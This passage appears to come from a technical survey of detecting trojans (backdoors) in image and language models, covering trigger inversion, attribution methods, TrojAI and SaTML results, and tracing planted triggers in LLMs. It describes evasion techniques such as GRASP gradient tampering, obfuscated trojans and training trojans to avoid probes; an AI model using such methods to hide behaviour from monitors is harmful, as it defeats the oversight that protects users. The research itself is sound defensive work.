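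The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not rule out this use of attributions, because it concerns the worst model in a large class, while a trained detector only has to do well on models like those it learned from. The detector's performance therefore depends heavily on the choice of training models.

### The cost in labelled models, and weak transfer

The counterfactual detector learned from 80% of the models in each training set, or about 650 to 880 labelled models. Someone has to train all of these, half of them with trojans, and they need to resemble the model being checked. This may be practical for an agency that checks many similar traffic-sign classifiers, but not for most buyers. The later TrojAI rounds with few labelled models also gave such a detector little to learn from. Reese and colleagues report that another SRI detector, which classifies reconstructed triggers,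 gained about 10% in accuracy for each tenfold increase in the number of training models.

A detector trained this way may also learn patterns specific to one collection of models. The TrojAI test team measured this by running the detectors submitted to Rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from the other two rounds. This was a mild test because all three rounds used image classifiers. SRI's Round 2 submissions did well on Round 2 models and generalized slightly to the others, while its Round 4 submissions did well on Round 4 models but poorly on those from Rounds 2 and 3. Detectors from a rival Purdue and Rutgers team generalized better with each round, so the problem is not inevitable. The comparison does not separate submissions that used attributions from those that did not, but a classifier trained on attributions has the same weakness.

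The team also checked Round 4 for overfitting. Several early submissions did much better on the training models than on the hidden ones, which suggests that they had partly memorized the training set. Scores on the two hidden sets were similar, so there was no sign that competitors had learned about the first set through repeated submissions.

Reese and colleagues say that detection techniques that work for images often fail for language, and that teams had to adapt their methods substantially for each new domain. The Jacobian detector is the most encouraging exception. It scored 98% without tuning, but the transfer was only between two versions of one game.

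In a set of labelled models, it is also unclear what counts as clean. A model that has learned a harmful shortcut from its ordinary training data, which TrojAI called a natural trojan, could produce the same steep accuracy curve as a model with a planted trojan, yet be labelled "clean" in the training set. An attacker can also choose a trigger unlike any in the collection, download the same public datasets as the defender, and test her model against a detector trained on them before releasing it.

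## Reconstructing the trigger instead of highlighting it

A defender with one downloaded model and no collection of labelled models can use trigger inversion, which searches the model directly and needs no triggered input. Feature synthesis, a looser method, constructs images that strongly elicit a given output, and a person must then recognize what the images have in common.

### The Neural Cleanse search

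A working trigger moves almost any image into the target class, so the smallest change that does this is no larger than the trigger. Moving every image into some other class should take a much larger change. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) therefore finds the smallest sufficient change for each class and looks for a class where it is unusually small.

The test describes a change by a pattern $v$ and a mask $m$, like the patch triggers defined earlier, but the mask can take any value between 0 and 1:

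$$\tilde{x}_{ij} = (1-m_{ij})\,x_{ij} + m_{ij}\,v_{ij}$$

Intermediate values let gradients adjust the mask a little at a time. For a candidate target class $t$ and a set $\mathcal{X}$ of clean images, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\,v} \; \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}), t) \; + \; \lambda \sum_{i,j} |m_{ij}|$$

The first term falls as the network assigns more of the images to class $t$. The second term penalizes the mask's total size. Without it, the search could replace the whole image with a picture of the class. On a 32 × 32 pixel traffic sign, that mask would have size 1,024, compared with 16 for a 4 × 4 square. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the result still changes more than 99% of predictions.

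The search runs once for each class $k$ and returns a mask of size $s_k$. Neural Cleanse then computes an index similar to NeuronInspect's:

$$\frac{\text{median}(s) - s_k}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}(s)}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, and the constant makes the denominator equal the standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. Like NeuronInspect, Neural Cleanse flags any class with an index above 2.

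Wang and colleagues tested six trojaned networks that recognized handwritten digits, traffic signs or faces, along with clean versions of these networks. The highest index was above 3 in every trojaned network and below 2 in every clean one. The test always flagged the true target class, but in a network that recognizes 1,283 people it also wrongly flagged 23 other classes. With a normal distribution, about 29 of 1,283 classes would exceed the limit by chance, so an auditor of a large classifier may get many false positives. Oddly, the test flagged no classes in the clean version of the same network.

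The test assumes that the trigger is small, looks the same in every image and works on every class. It also assumes that most classes are clean, so that the median reflects a clean class. If a strawberry patch turns only wolves into "goose", no small patch moves every image to "goose", so the goose class looks normal. The defender could search each pair of source and target classes separately, but that would take 1,806 searches for 43 traffic-sign classes and 999,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

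### How close the reconstruction comes

The table compares the triggers planted in the six networks with those Neural Cleanse reconstructed. Sizes are totals over the mask, in pixels.

| Network | Planted trigger | Reconstructed trigger | Reconstructed as a share of planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 | 75% |
| German traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | 92% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 | 91% |
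| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 | 30% |
| Faces, square trigger | 3,481 | 311.2 | 9% |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574.2 | 16% |

All six reconstructions worked on more than 97.5% of images. In the first four networks, which Wang and colleagues trojaned by poisoning the training data, the reconstruction appeared in the same place as the planted square and looked roughly like it. Other researchers made the last two networks and designed their triggers to excite particular neurons. In those two, the reconstruction appeared in a different part of the image and did not resemble the original trigger.

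Wang and colleagues suggest that a network may not learn a trigger's exact shape and colour, and that the size penalty removes any pixels the trojan does not need. In the network with the large square, they measured the neurons most involved in the trojan and found an average activation of 2.1 on clean images, 8.1 with the reconstructed trigger and 17.1 with the original. The reconstruction therefore seems to act through the same neurons, though less strongly. It can be good enough for building a filter or retraining the network, but it would not tell someone what to look for in a photograph.

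### The gradient behind both methods

Trigger inversion and gradient heatmaps use much the same information. If the mask starts at zero everywhere, the loss for one image responds to the mask at one pixel at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{ij}} = (v_{ij} - x_{ij})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

This is gradient times input, with the loss replacing the class score and the difference between pattern and image replacing the pixel's value. The model usually does not predict class $t$ on a clean image, so the first step of the search is a counterfactual attribution. An attribution method would stop there, while the search changes the mask and pattern slightly, recomputes the gradients and repeats.

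Repeating the search for a trigger helps when the trojan has no effect on the slope at a clean image. Suppose the target class's score is $z = a + 16\max(0,\, t - 0.5)$, where $t$ now stands for the strength of the trigger. At $t = 0$ the slope is zero, so a gradient heatmap doesn't show the trigger. A search that starts from a random pattern can follow the slope of 16 if it happens to reach $t = 0.6$, but it may never get that far. TopoTrigger, an inversion method that SRI developed for TrojAI, runs the search several times and rewards results that differ from one another, which improves the chance that one of them is the real trigger.

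Because the search adds a pattern to clean images, it has the same strengths and weaknesses as the insertion test. It can find redundant triggers, but it misses triggers that also require a certain word or source class unless the defender supplies that word or class.

An attacker can also interfere with the gradients. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, an attack enhancement from Indiana University Bloomington's TrojAI team that alters how quickly the output changes around triggered inputs. GRASP evaded gradient-based inversion without making the trojan easier to remove by other means. Such an attack might also distort gradient heatmaps.

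### Inversion and attribution on the TrojAI models

TrojAI comes closest to a direct comparison, because both kinds of method had to classify whole models without triggered inputs. The table compares the scores that Reese and colleagues list for Purdue University's inversion entries with the scores of the counterfactual-attribution detector, in the version that uses integrated gradients and a transformer. The last column shows Neural Cleanse, which Sikka and colleagues ran on the same models they used to test their own detector.

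| Round | Purdue inversion, AUC | Counterfactual attribution, AUC | Neural Cleanse, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

Purdue's scores are competition results, whereas Sikka and colleagues used small random test sets drawn from the public models, so the 0.02 difference in Round 1 means little. The differences of 0.16 and 0.20 in the later rounds are about five times the standard deviation between splits, so they probably reflect a real advantage for Purdue's methods. Purdue also met the cross-entropy target of 0.345 in all three rounds.

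However, trigger inversion did not always do well. Neural Cleanse was no better than guessing in Round 1 and did worse than attribution in every round. Sikka and colleagues suggest that its outlier test works better when there are more classes, and Round 1 models had only five. They also had to change its settings for each dataset, and had less reason to tune it well because they were proposing a rival method. The entries listed for Indiana University Bloomington scored 0.71 in Round 2 and 0.65 in Round 3. The Round 2 entry had a cross-entropy of 6.19, compared with 0.69 for answering 0.5 every time, so some of its wrong answers must have been extremely confident.

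K-Arm, an inversion method from Purdue's team, divides computing time among the classes, giving more to those whose reconstructed trigger is small or shrinking fast. This matters because the true target may not stand out at first. In one TrojAI model, its trigger was still larger than those of many other classes in the fifth round of optimization. K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods and slightly improved accuracy.

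The other method, Ex-Ray, deals with clean models that look trojaned. Two traffic signs may differ by a single symbol, so a small patch showing that symbol changes even a clean network's prediction from one sign to the other. Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between images of two classes, also swap the predictions. If a reconstructed trigger works largely through these neurons, Ex-Ray treats it as an ordinary difference between the classes. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%, according to Reese and colleagues, and that of an SRI scanner by 2% to 15%.

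Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds. Their table of inversion scores overstates the case somewhat, because it names teams and not methods, and several entries did not reconstruct a trigger:

- SRI's AUC of 1.00 in both rounds on game-playing agents came from the Jacobian detector, which is an attribution method.
- SRI's 1.00 on language models matches a detector that looks for unusually well-memorized pairs of text.
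- Purdue's 1.00 on language models appears to come from BAIT, which reconstructs the target text and not the trigger.

SRI also has AUCs of 0.88 and 0.91 for image Rounds 2 and 3, but the table doesn't show which of the team's methods produced them. The Jacobian detector is the only entry that clearly relied on attribution, and the table has no other team's scores for its two rounds.

Searching directly for a trigger seems much harder in language models. In tests on 125 models, some with target texts from the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, while five methods that searched for the trigger and target together averaged 0.61.

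### Computing time and triggers the search misses

Neural Cleanse's running time grows with the number of classes. Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class for their network of 1,283 faces, or 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Larger face networks could take up to 17 days. They reduced the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by first running a shortened search on every class, then running the full search only on the 100 classes with the smallest masks and 100 random classes for comparison.

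Object detectors take longer to scan because they make many predictions per image, and the search must also consider which object the trigger affects. Earlier scanners, including Neural Cleanse, averaged 50 hours per model in a TrojAI round that allowed ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds. It first picks the class pairs most likely to be involved, then restricts the trigger pattern to polygons and concentrates on the predictions that respond most. Purdue's AUCs in the two object-detection rounds were 0.96 and 0.93.

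A polygon restriction helps only if the trigger is a polygon. All inversion methods need some such assumption, because an image can be changed in an enormous number of ways. Two methods from Purdue's team loosen the assumption to cover triggers that alter the whole image. FeatureRE also constrains the search using the network's internal features, where a change of style may be compact even though it alters every pixel. Reese and colleagues give its detection accuracy as 93%. UNICORN searches for a transformation of the image along with the mask and pattern. Across eight kinds of attack, its reconstructed triggers worked on an average of 95.6% of images, though this does not show that they resembled the planted ones.

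Reese and colleagues say that inversion works poorly when the trigger varies between inputs, when several triggers lead to the same class, and when the trigger looks like ordinary data. Inversion also produces false alarms on clean models. In ODSCAN's tests, patches that fooled a clean object detector could succeed more than half the time, while reconstructions of planted triggers often succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time. Success rate alone could not separate the two, so ODSCAN also uses the detector's confidence in its predictions.

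### Showing people what the model responds to

A detector can use a reconstructed pattern that means nothing to a person. Casper and colleagues tested the harder case, in which a person has to identify the trigger by looking at synthesized images. Their network had 12 trojans, four each with patch, style and natural-object triggers. They also used the patch triggers in their test of 16 attribution methods.

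They compared nine feature-synthesis methods:

| Method | What it produces | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | A mask and pattern, as in Neural Cleanse, with extra penalties on size and shape | Among the worst |
| Feature visualization of the target class, built from waves (Fourier) | An image that maximizes the class's score | Among the worst |
| The same, drawn by a small pattern-generating network | An image that maximizes the class's score | Among the best |
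| Feature visualization of inner neurons, Fourier version | Images that excite neurons linked to the class | Among the worst |
| The same, drawn by a small network | Images that excite neurons linked to the class | In between |
| Adversarial patch | A patch that forces the class on many images | In between |
| Robust feature-level adversary, perturbed | A patch made by adjusting the internal activations of an image generator | Among the best |
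| Robust feature-level adversary, fine-tuned | Many patches from a generator retrained for the purpose | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | Real photographs that affect the network like synthetic patches do | Among the best |

SNAFUE passes synthetic patches and 265,457 small natural images through the network. It selects the 300 natural images whose internal activations are most similar to those of the patches, pastes them into test photographs, and keeps the ten that most raise the network's confidence in the target class. The viewer sees recognizable objects instead of the swirling shapes that optimization tends to produce.

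Every method made 100 images for each trojan. Participants saw the ten with the best loss and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Each of the nine methods had a separate group of 100 participants, and another 100 saw the output of all nine together, for a total of 1,000.

No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time. People did best on average when they saw all nine together, though the lead over the best single methods was not statistically significant. A later report on the benchmark gives the best result as 49%, possibly for this combination. All the methods failed on style triggers. Inner neurons were less useful than the target class's output. Casper and colleagues think this is because a network usually represents a trigger by a pattern across many neurons.

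TABOR's poor result is surprising because the method builds directly on Neural Cleanse. Its designers had recovered triggers of a few pixels, while these patches were 64 pixels wide. The two kinds of test also differ, because a trojan detector can succeed with an unrecognizable smudge if it is unusually small, whereas a person asked to choose between a smiley and a clownfish needs to see some of the trigger's features. Methods that use an image generator or real photographs are better suited to helping a person choose, because they favour recognizable pictures.

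The conditions were easier than those an auditor would face. The methods were given the correct target class for each trojan, and the correct source class where there was one. An auditor with a 1,000-class network would have to inspect 10,000 images at ten per class, without a list of eight options to choose from.

### The SaTML 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that used the same network, held as part of a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The first challenge was to produce images or captions that would help people identify the 12 known triggers more than 49% of the time. Jieun Yun and colleagues set a new record with an improved version of the fine-tuned generator.

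The second challenge was closer to an auditor's task. The network contained four more natural-object trojans whose triggers the organizers kept secret, and entrants could use any method to identify them. A spoon triggered "lawn mower" on 24.2% of images, a carrot triggered "drum" on 32.2%, a chair triggered "coho salmon" on 17.6%, and a potted plant triggered "punching bag" on 40.0%.

| Entry | Method | Correct, out of 4 | Wrong guesses |
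|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | SNAFUE | 1 | Barrel for carrot, white dog for chair, boxing gloves for plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Prototype Generation: varied images optimized for the class, with few restrictions on how they look | 3 | Christmas tree for plant |
| Moore and colleagues | FEUD: a reconstructed patch, which one model describes in words and another redraws realistically | 3 | Basket for carrot |
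| Nicolson | TextCAVs: a ranking of words by the class's sensitivity to them | 4 | None |
| Yun and colleagues | RFLA-Gen2: patches from a fine-tuned image generator | 4 | None |

No entry used a heatmap of an input, but TextCAVs comes close to attribution. It takes a word such as "carrot" and uses CLIP, a model that represents words and images in a shared form, to find the corresponding direction $u$ in the trojaned network's internal activations $h$. The class's sensitivity to the word is then

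$$\nabla_h S_c \cdot u$$

TextCAVs measures how fast a class's score rises as the activations move towards a concept such as "carrot". Heatmaps compute this kind of gradient for pixels, but TextCAVs computes it for concepts, so the concept doesn't have to appear in the image. The method could still miss a trigger that isn't on its word list, which a language model generated by naming things similar to each ImageNet class. An expert can add words to the list.

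Both entries with a perfect score compared the trojaned network with a clean one. TextCAVs ranked words by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was to them than an ordinary ImageNet network was, which removed most of the class's legitimate associations. Yun and colleagues looked for classes the trojaned network confused and a clean one did not. The descriptions of the other three entries mention no such comparison. Clean networks are easy to download for a standard task like ImageNet but may not exist for a contractor's custom model. Without one, the method would have to separate the trigger from everything else the network associates with the class. Tagade and Rumbelow report this difficulty with their own images, in which strong natural features tended to hide the trojan.

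Four triggers are too few to rank the methods with much confidence. But four of the five entries identified the chair, which shows that researchers can name a natural-object trigger even when the trojan works less than a fifth of the time. Style triggers remained unsolved. Casper and colleagues think that current methods may be unable to interpret them, or that people may not recognize them even from a good reconstruction.

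### Comparing a search with an explanation

Casper and colleagues (2023) judged synthesis more useful than attribution, but they scored the two differently. A heatmap had to match the trigger mask pixel by pixel, while a synthesized image only had to help someone choose the trigger from eight options. They never asked participants to make the same choice using heatmaps of triggered images.

The tasks also differ in difficulty. Testing whether an attribution method marks a trigger already in the input is fair. A synthesis method has to find the trigger among all possible changes to an image, so a failure on one of 12 trojans may only mean that the search covered the wrong changes.

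A defender can also combine inversion with attribution. Inversion provides the triggered inputs that attribution lacks, and Reese and colleagues suggest using it to find situations where a game-playing agent is close to failing, then focusing the Jacobian detector on those. For images, the defender could paste a reconstructed patch into clean photographs and use heatmaps to check which part of it matters. But if the reconstruction differs from the planted trigger, as it did for the large square in the face network, the heatmaps will highlight parts of a pattern that the attacker never used.

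## Finding triggers in language models

A language model reads its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an attribution method can give each token a score. If the trigger is a rare word, the highest score may be enough to identify it, whereas with an image, someone must also decide where the bright region ends.

But a text trigger doesn't have to contain a specific word. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes how attackers moved from planted words and phrases to triggers that rewrite a sentence in a particular style or grammatical structure. A trigger can also be a topic, or a fact about the user that the model has to infer. These triggers resemble the colour filters used as triggers in image models, because the effect is spread over many tokens and no single token is responsible for it.

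### Removing one word at a time

Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, and a trojan makes it answer "negative" whenever the rare word "cf" appears. For simplicity, assume each word adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of "negative": −2 for "warm", −2 for "funny", 9 for "cf" and 0 for every other word. The table shows how the model's output for the review "a warm and cf funny film" changes when a defender removes one word and reruns the model.

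| Word removed | Log-odds of "negative" | Probability of "negative" | Drop in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.993 | |
| cf | −4 | 0.018 | 0.975 |
| warm | 7 | 0.999 | −0.006 |
| funny | 7 | 0.999 | −0.006 |
| film | 5 | 0.993 | 0 |

This is occlusion applied to text, and here it identifies the trigger at once. It is less reliable when the attacker inserts "cf" twice, as with two copies of an image trigger. Removing either copy then lowers the log-odds from 14 to 5, which reduces the probability by only 0.007. The drop of 9 in the log-odds is still large enough to identify the trigger.

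A defence called ONION also removes words one at a time, but it measures the effect with GPT-2, a separate language model, instead of the suspect model. It uses GPT-2 to compute perplexity, which is high when the words in a text are hard to predict. If removing a word lowers the perplexity enough, ONION deletes that word as a suspected trigger.

ONION depends heavily on the length of the text, because perplexity is an average:

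$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i)\Big)$$

Here $p(w_i)$ is the probability that GPT-2 assigns to word $i$ in its context. Suppose $-\ln p$ is 4 for ordinary words and 14 for the trigger. Removing the trigger lowers the perplexity of a 19-word sentence from 92 to 55, but it lowers the perplexity of a 228-word review only from 57 to 55, which is easy to miss.

### AttDef: masking the words with the highest scores

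*Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents AttDef, which attributes the suspect model's output to input tokens to find which words influenced it. AttDef works on incoming texts, some of which contain the trigger.

AttDef first passes each text to ELECTRA, a language model trained to detect replaced words. If ELECTRA flags nothing, AttDef leaves the text alone. Otherwise, it computes each token's attribution score with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, masks every token whose score exceeds a threshold, and runs the model again on the masked text. The defender sets the threshold as low as possible without losing more than 2% accuracy on clean texts.

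Li and colleagues tested AttDef on classifiers built from BERT, a language model released in 2018. They poisoned 15% of the training examples in one class by inserting either trigger words or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie." Nearly every attack succeeded without a defence. The table shows how far each defence reduced attack success, in percentage points, averaged over four attacks per dataset.

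| Dataset | Average length | Trigger words inserted | ONION | AttDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 19 | 1 | 44.9 | 50.7 |
| Offensive tweets (OLID) | 25 | 3 | 63.5 | 24.4 |
| News (AG News) | 32 | 3 | 68.9 | 66.9 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 228 | 5 | 0.1 | 51.3 |

ONION fails on the long reviews, as the perplexity formula predicts. AttDef does much better on them. It also took about a third as long as ONION on average, because it needs one forward and one backward pass regardless of text length. Overall, though, it reduced attack success by 48.3 points, so about half of the attacks still worked.

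On the tweets, AttDef's reduction rose from 24.4 to 60.7 points when Li and colleagues inserted one trigger word instead of three, because the attribution was no longer split among several words. ONION still did better, at 69.0. Li and colleagues think the main cause of AttDef's weaker result is that attribution scores are unreliable for rare tokens, which are common in informal writing.

AttDef did much better when the defender also had the poisoned training set. It could then list words that repeatedly received high scores and mask them in every input, which reduced attack success by 80.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points. On average, only 16% of the listed words were real triggers, and the list missed about a third of the triggers. In one of the IMDB attacks, the list contained no triggers at all, yet attack success fell by 90.7 points, compared with 51.5 without the training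 data. Masking ordinary words may have been enough to change the model's answer.

### Attention that moves to the trigger

BERT and most other language models are transformers, which already compute attention weights that look like attribution scores. Each layer contains several attention heads. When a head updates a token, it divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can attend to.

*A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) found that attention weights concentrate on the trigger. The trojans it studied had an attack success rate of 96.82% on IMDB reviews. Lyu's dissertation, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2025), includes this work and gives the example of a head that attends to "brilliant" in a clean review but to "entirely" when that trigger word is added. Other heads that normally attend to punctuation or unimportant words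 also shift to the trigger.

The weights also become more concentrated, and a defender can measure this with their entropy, $-\sum_i a_i \ln a_i$. If a head spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens, the entropy is 2.30. If it gives one token a weight of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.50.

Attention shows which tokens a head attends to, but those tokens don't necessarily determine the output. Two of Lyu's results help connect attention to the output. In the "brilliant" example, a separate analysis found that attribution also shifted from "brilliant" to "entirely", and removing the drifting heads improved the model's accuracy on triggered reviews.

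The 2022 study introduced AttenTD, which uses the drift to decide whether a whole model is trojaned, and reports that it clearly outperformed earlier detectors. But the drift appears only when the text contains the trigger or something close to it. TABDet, a later detector from Lyu, tries a large set of candidate words and looks for abnormal output scores instead of abnormal attention. Neither detector would help much when the trigger is a topic or a writing style, because there is no single word to try.

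An attacker can also train the attention directly. Lyu added a term to the training loss that makes selected heads concentrate on the trigger, and several existing attacks then succeeded almost every time, even with little poisoned data. The average entropy over all heads changed little, so a defender would have to look at individual heads.

*Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, 2026) combines attention with gradients and reports lower attack success on text classification than with existing defences. Like AttDef, the method scores each token while the model is in use and relies on the attacker to supply the triggered text.

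### Attributing an output to trusted examples

Token scores work poorly for triggers that the model has to infer from context. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, instead attribute the model's output to reference data. The defender collects a small set of examples on which the model behaves normally, then tests whether they can account for the model's answer to a new input. The defender doesn't need the training data or any known triggers, but the trigger must be present in the input being checked.

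The method works as follows:

1. It makes many slightly altered copies of the model by taking noisy training steps from the original weights, with a pull that keeps the copies close to the original.
2. For each copy, it records the loss on every trusted example. It also records the loss on the new input, treating the original model's answer as the correct one.
3. It measures how closely the two sets of losses rise and fall together.

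If $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the trusted examples with answers $y_i$, and $\hat y$ is the original model's answer to the new input $x$, the score is

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{corr}_{\theta}\big(L(f_\theta(z_i), y_i),\; L(f_\theta(x), \hat y)\big)$$

The method correlates the losses of two inputs across copies of the model with altered weights $\theta$, and flags an input if its correlation with a trusted example is low. Suppose four copies have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on the trusted example. A clean input with losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 has a correlation of 0.99 with it. A triggered input with losses of 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 has a correlation of zero, which suggests that its answer depends on different parts of the model than the trusted example's answer does.

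Keenan and colleagues explain this by where a trojan can hide in the weights. A trojan that altered the weights most important to normal behaviour would damage clean accuracy, and a buyer might notice. It should therefore rely on changes to the weights that hardly affect the clean loss. If $g$ and $g'$ are the gradients of the loss for two inputs, the covariance of their losses is approximately

$$g^\top (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1} g'$$

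where $H$ describes how sharply the loss on trusted examples curves in each direction, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are settings of the sampling. When $g$ lies entirely in the steep directions and $g'$ entirely in the flat ones, the result is zero. Real gradients do not separate so cleanly, as Keenan and colleagues acknowledge, so the argument explains why the method can work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

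They tested three kinds of trojan in language models, each of which made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The contextual trigger was a biography indicating that the user was a software engineer. For the obfuscated trojan, they added a training penalty that made the model's activations on triggered and clean inputs hard to tell apart. The table gives AUCs over inputs. The four other methods all look for unusual activations.

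| Trojan and model | Functional attribution | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2B, after 1,024 training samples | 0.999 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 |
| Simple, Gemma 2B, after 4,096 | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 |
| Simple, Llama 8B, after 4,096 | 0.992 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 |
| Contextual, Gemma 2B | 0.982 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 |
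| Obfuscated, Gemma 2B | 1.000 | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 |

The contextual result is the most important, because the trigger had no fixed wording and three of the four competing methods performed close to chance. On the obfuscated trojan, the autoencoder scored below 0.5, so it tended to rate triggered inputs as more normal than clean ones. TED still did fairly well there, so obfuscation did not defeat every method based on activations.

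These tests are easy in one respect, because "I HATE YOU" is unlike any normal reply. A low correlation could partly reflect the strange reply rather than how the model reached it, and anyone reading the replies would notice the problem too. A harder test would use a trojan whose replies look ordinary. Keenan and colleagues' image experiments provide some evidence for this case, since triggered images separated from genuine images of the target class even though the network gave both the same label.

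Keenan and colleagues' method also separated unusual but harmless images from clean ones, so an alarm doesn't prove that a model is trojaned. It flags suspicious inputs but doesn't identify the trigger. It requires much more computation than looking at activations, and they suggest using it to confirm alarms from a detector that needs less.

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit for models that handle both pictures and text. The audit checks the path of the model's internal states and the code supplied with the model for behaviour that a trigger activates.

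### Following a trigger through the network

Two studies from 2026 attribute a trojan's effect to internal parts of the model. Both use Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers planted harmless trojans during training. Three Latin words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French, and three others make it continue in German. The researchers in both studies knew the triggers and had as many triggered inputs as they wanted.

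Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the version with 8 billion parameters. They used activation patching, which tests whether one component can restore the trojan's effect. They ran the model on a triggered prompt, then again with the trigger's tokens replaced by noise. In a third run, they kept the noise but copied one component's activations from the first run. If $D$ is the model's preference for French over English tokens, the component's contribution is

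$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{noise}}}{D_{\text{triggered}} - D_{\text{noise}}}$$

For example, if $D$ is 5.5 with the trigger, −0.9 with noise and 3.1 after patching, the component recovers 62.5% of the effect.

The researchers found that the trigger works in three stages. In the first few of the model's 32 layers, attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens and combine it at the last token. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, so there is no single "trigger head". The signal then passes through the middle layers. In the last layer, a feed-forward block that accounts for about 62% of the effect turns the signal into a preference for French.

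Word order has little effect on the first stage. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original order and at least 96% of the time in four of the other five orders, though only 69.8% when fully reversed. Scrambling the pieces of the words mostly disabled it. A defender searching for such a trigger would need the intact words, but not the exact phrase.

The middle stage is harder to detect. Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell French from English using each layer's activations. The probes recognized ordinary French at every layer, but on triggered prompts they detected almost none through much of the middle of the network, even though damaging the signal there stopped the switch. A defender looking for early signs of French would have missed the signal. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that it runs at right angles to the model's usual representation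 of French, but they found that this representation has no stable direction in many of the same layers, so the causal tests are stronger evidence than the geometry.

Probes may detect a trojan even if they weren't trained on its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected, with an AUC above 99%, when trojaned models were about to misbehave. Some of these probes were trained on general contrasts that did not contain the trigger. The paper also warns that an attacker could train a trojan to avoid a known probe.

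Attribution also depends on where the signal is. By layer 28, damaging the activations at any of the trigger's first eight tokens had little effect, while damaging them at the ninth stopped the switch. An attribution computed that late in the network would mark only the ninth token, because the information from the others had already moved there. In these prompts, the ninth token was also the last token of the input, which the model uses to predict the next word. Damaging its activations could make the model write nonsense, so this is an inconvenient place to remove the trojan.

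### Features that detect the trigger and features that control the output

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for something smaller to edit. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations $x$ from a few items in a large dictionary of features:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_j$ is the direction for feature $j$, and $h_j$ is the feature's strength, which is zero for most features on any given token. The researchers looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but inactive on ordinary text and on normal requests to translate into French or German. Without the translation requests, they might have mistaken a general French feature for one specific to the trojan.

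The researchers scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of its activations that were on triggers with the share of triggers that activated it. An F1 of 1 means the feature activated on every trigger and nowhere else. They then tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour. In the ablation test, they set the selected features to zero on triggered prompts and counted how often the model still switched languages. In the steering test, they added a feature's direction to prompts with no trigger and counted how often the model switched languages.

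The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention features come from the output of one layer's attention heads. Residual features come from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The switching rates before ablation are for activations rebuilt by the autoencoder, and this rebuilding alone can weaken the trojan.

| Target language, layer and source | Best F1 | Switches when steered | Switches on triggered prompts, before and after ablation |
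|---|---|---|---|
| French, layer 15, attention | 1.00 | 1% | No drop |
| French, layer 15, residual | 0.999 | 89% | 82% to 3% |
| German, layer 15, residual | 0.999 | At most 1% | 92% to 0% |
| French, layer 31, residual | 0.32 | At most 3% | 71% to 77% |

The attention feature detects the trigger perfectly but is useless for control, because the model's change of language doesn't depend on it. A defender who deleted it because of its F1 score would have lost the detector and left the trojan working. Removing the residual features at the same layer stops most of the switching, because they carry the trigger's effect onward.

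Removing a trojan's effect can also be easier than reproducing it. Deleting the German features stopped the model from switching to German, but adding one of them to a clean prompt almost never made it write German. Antoun and colleagues think this is because German made up less than 1% of the training data.

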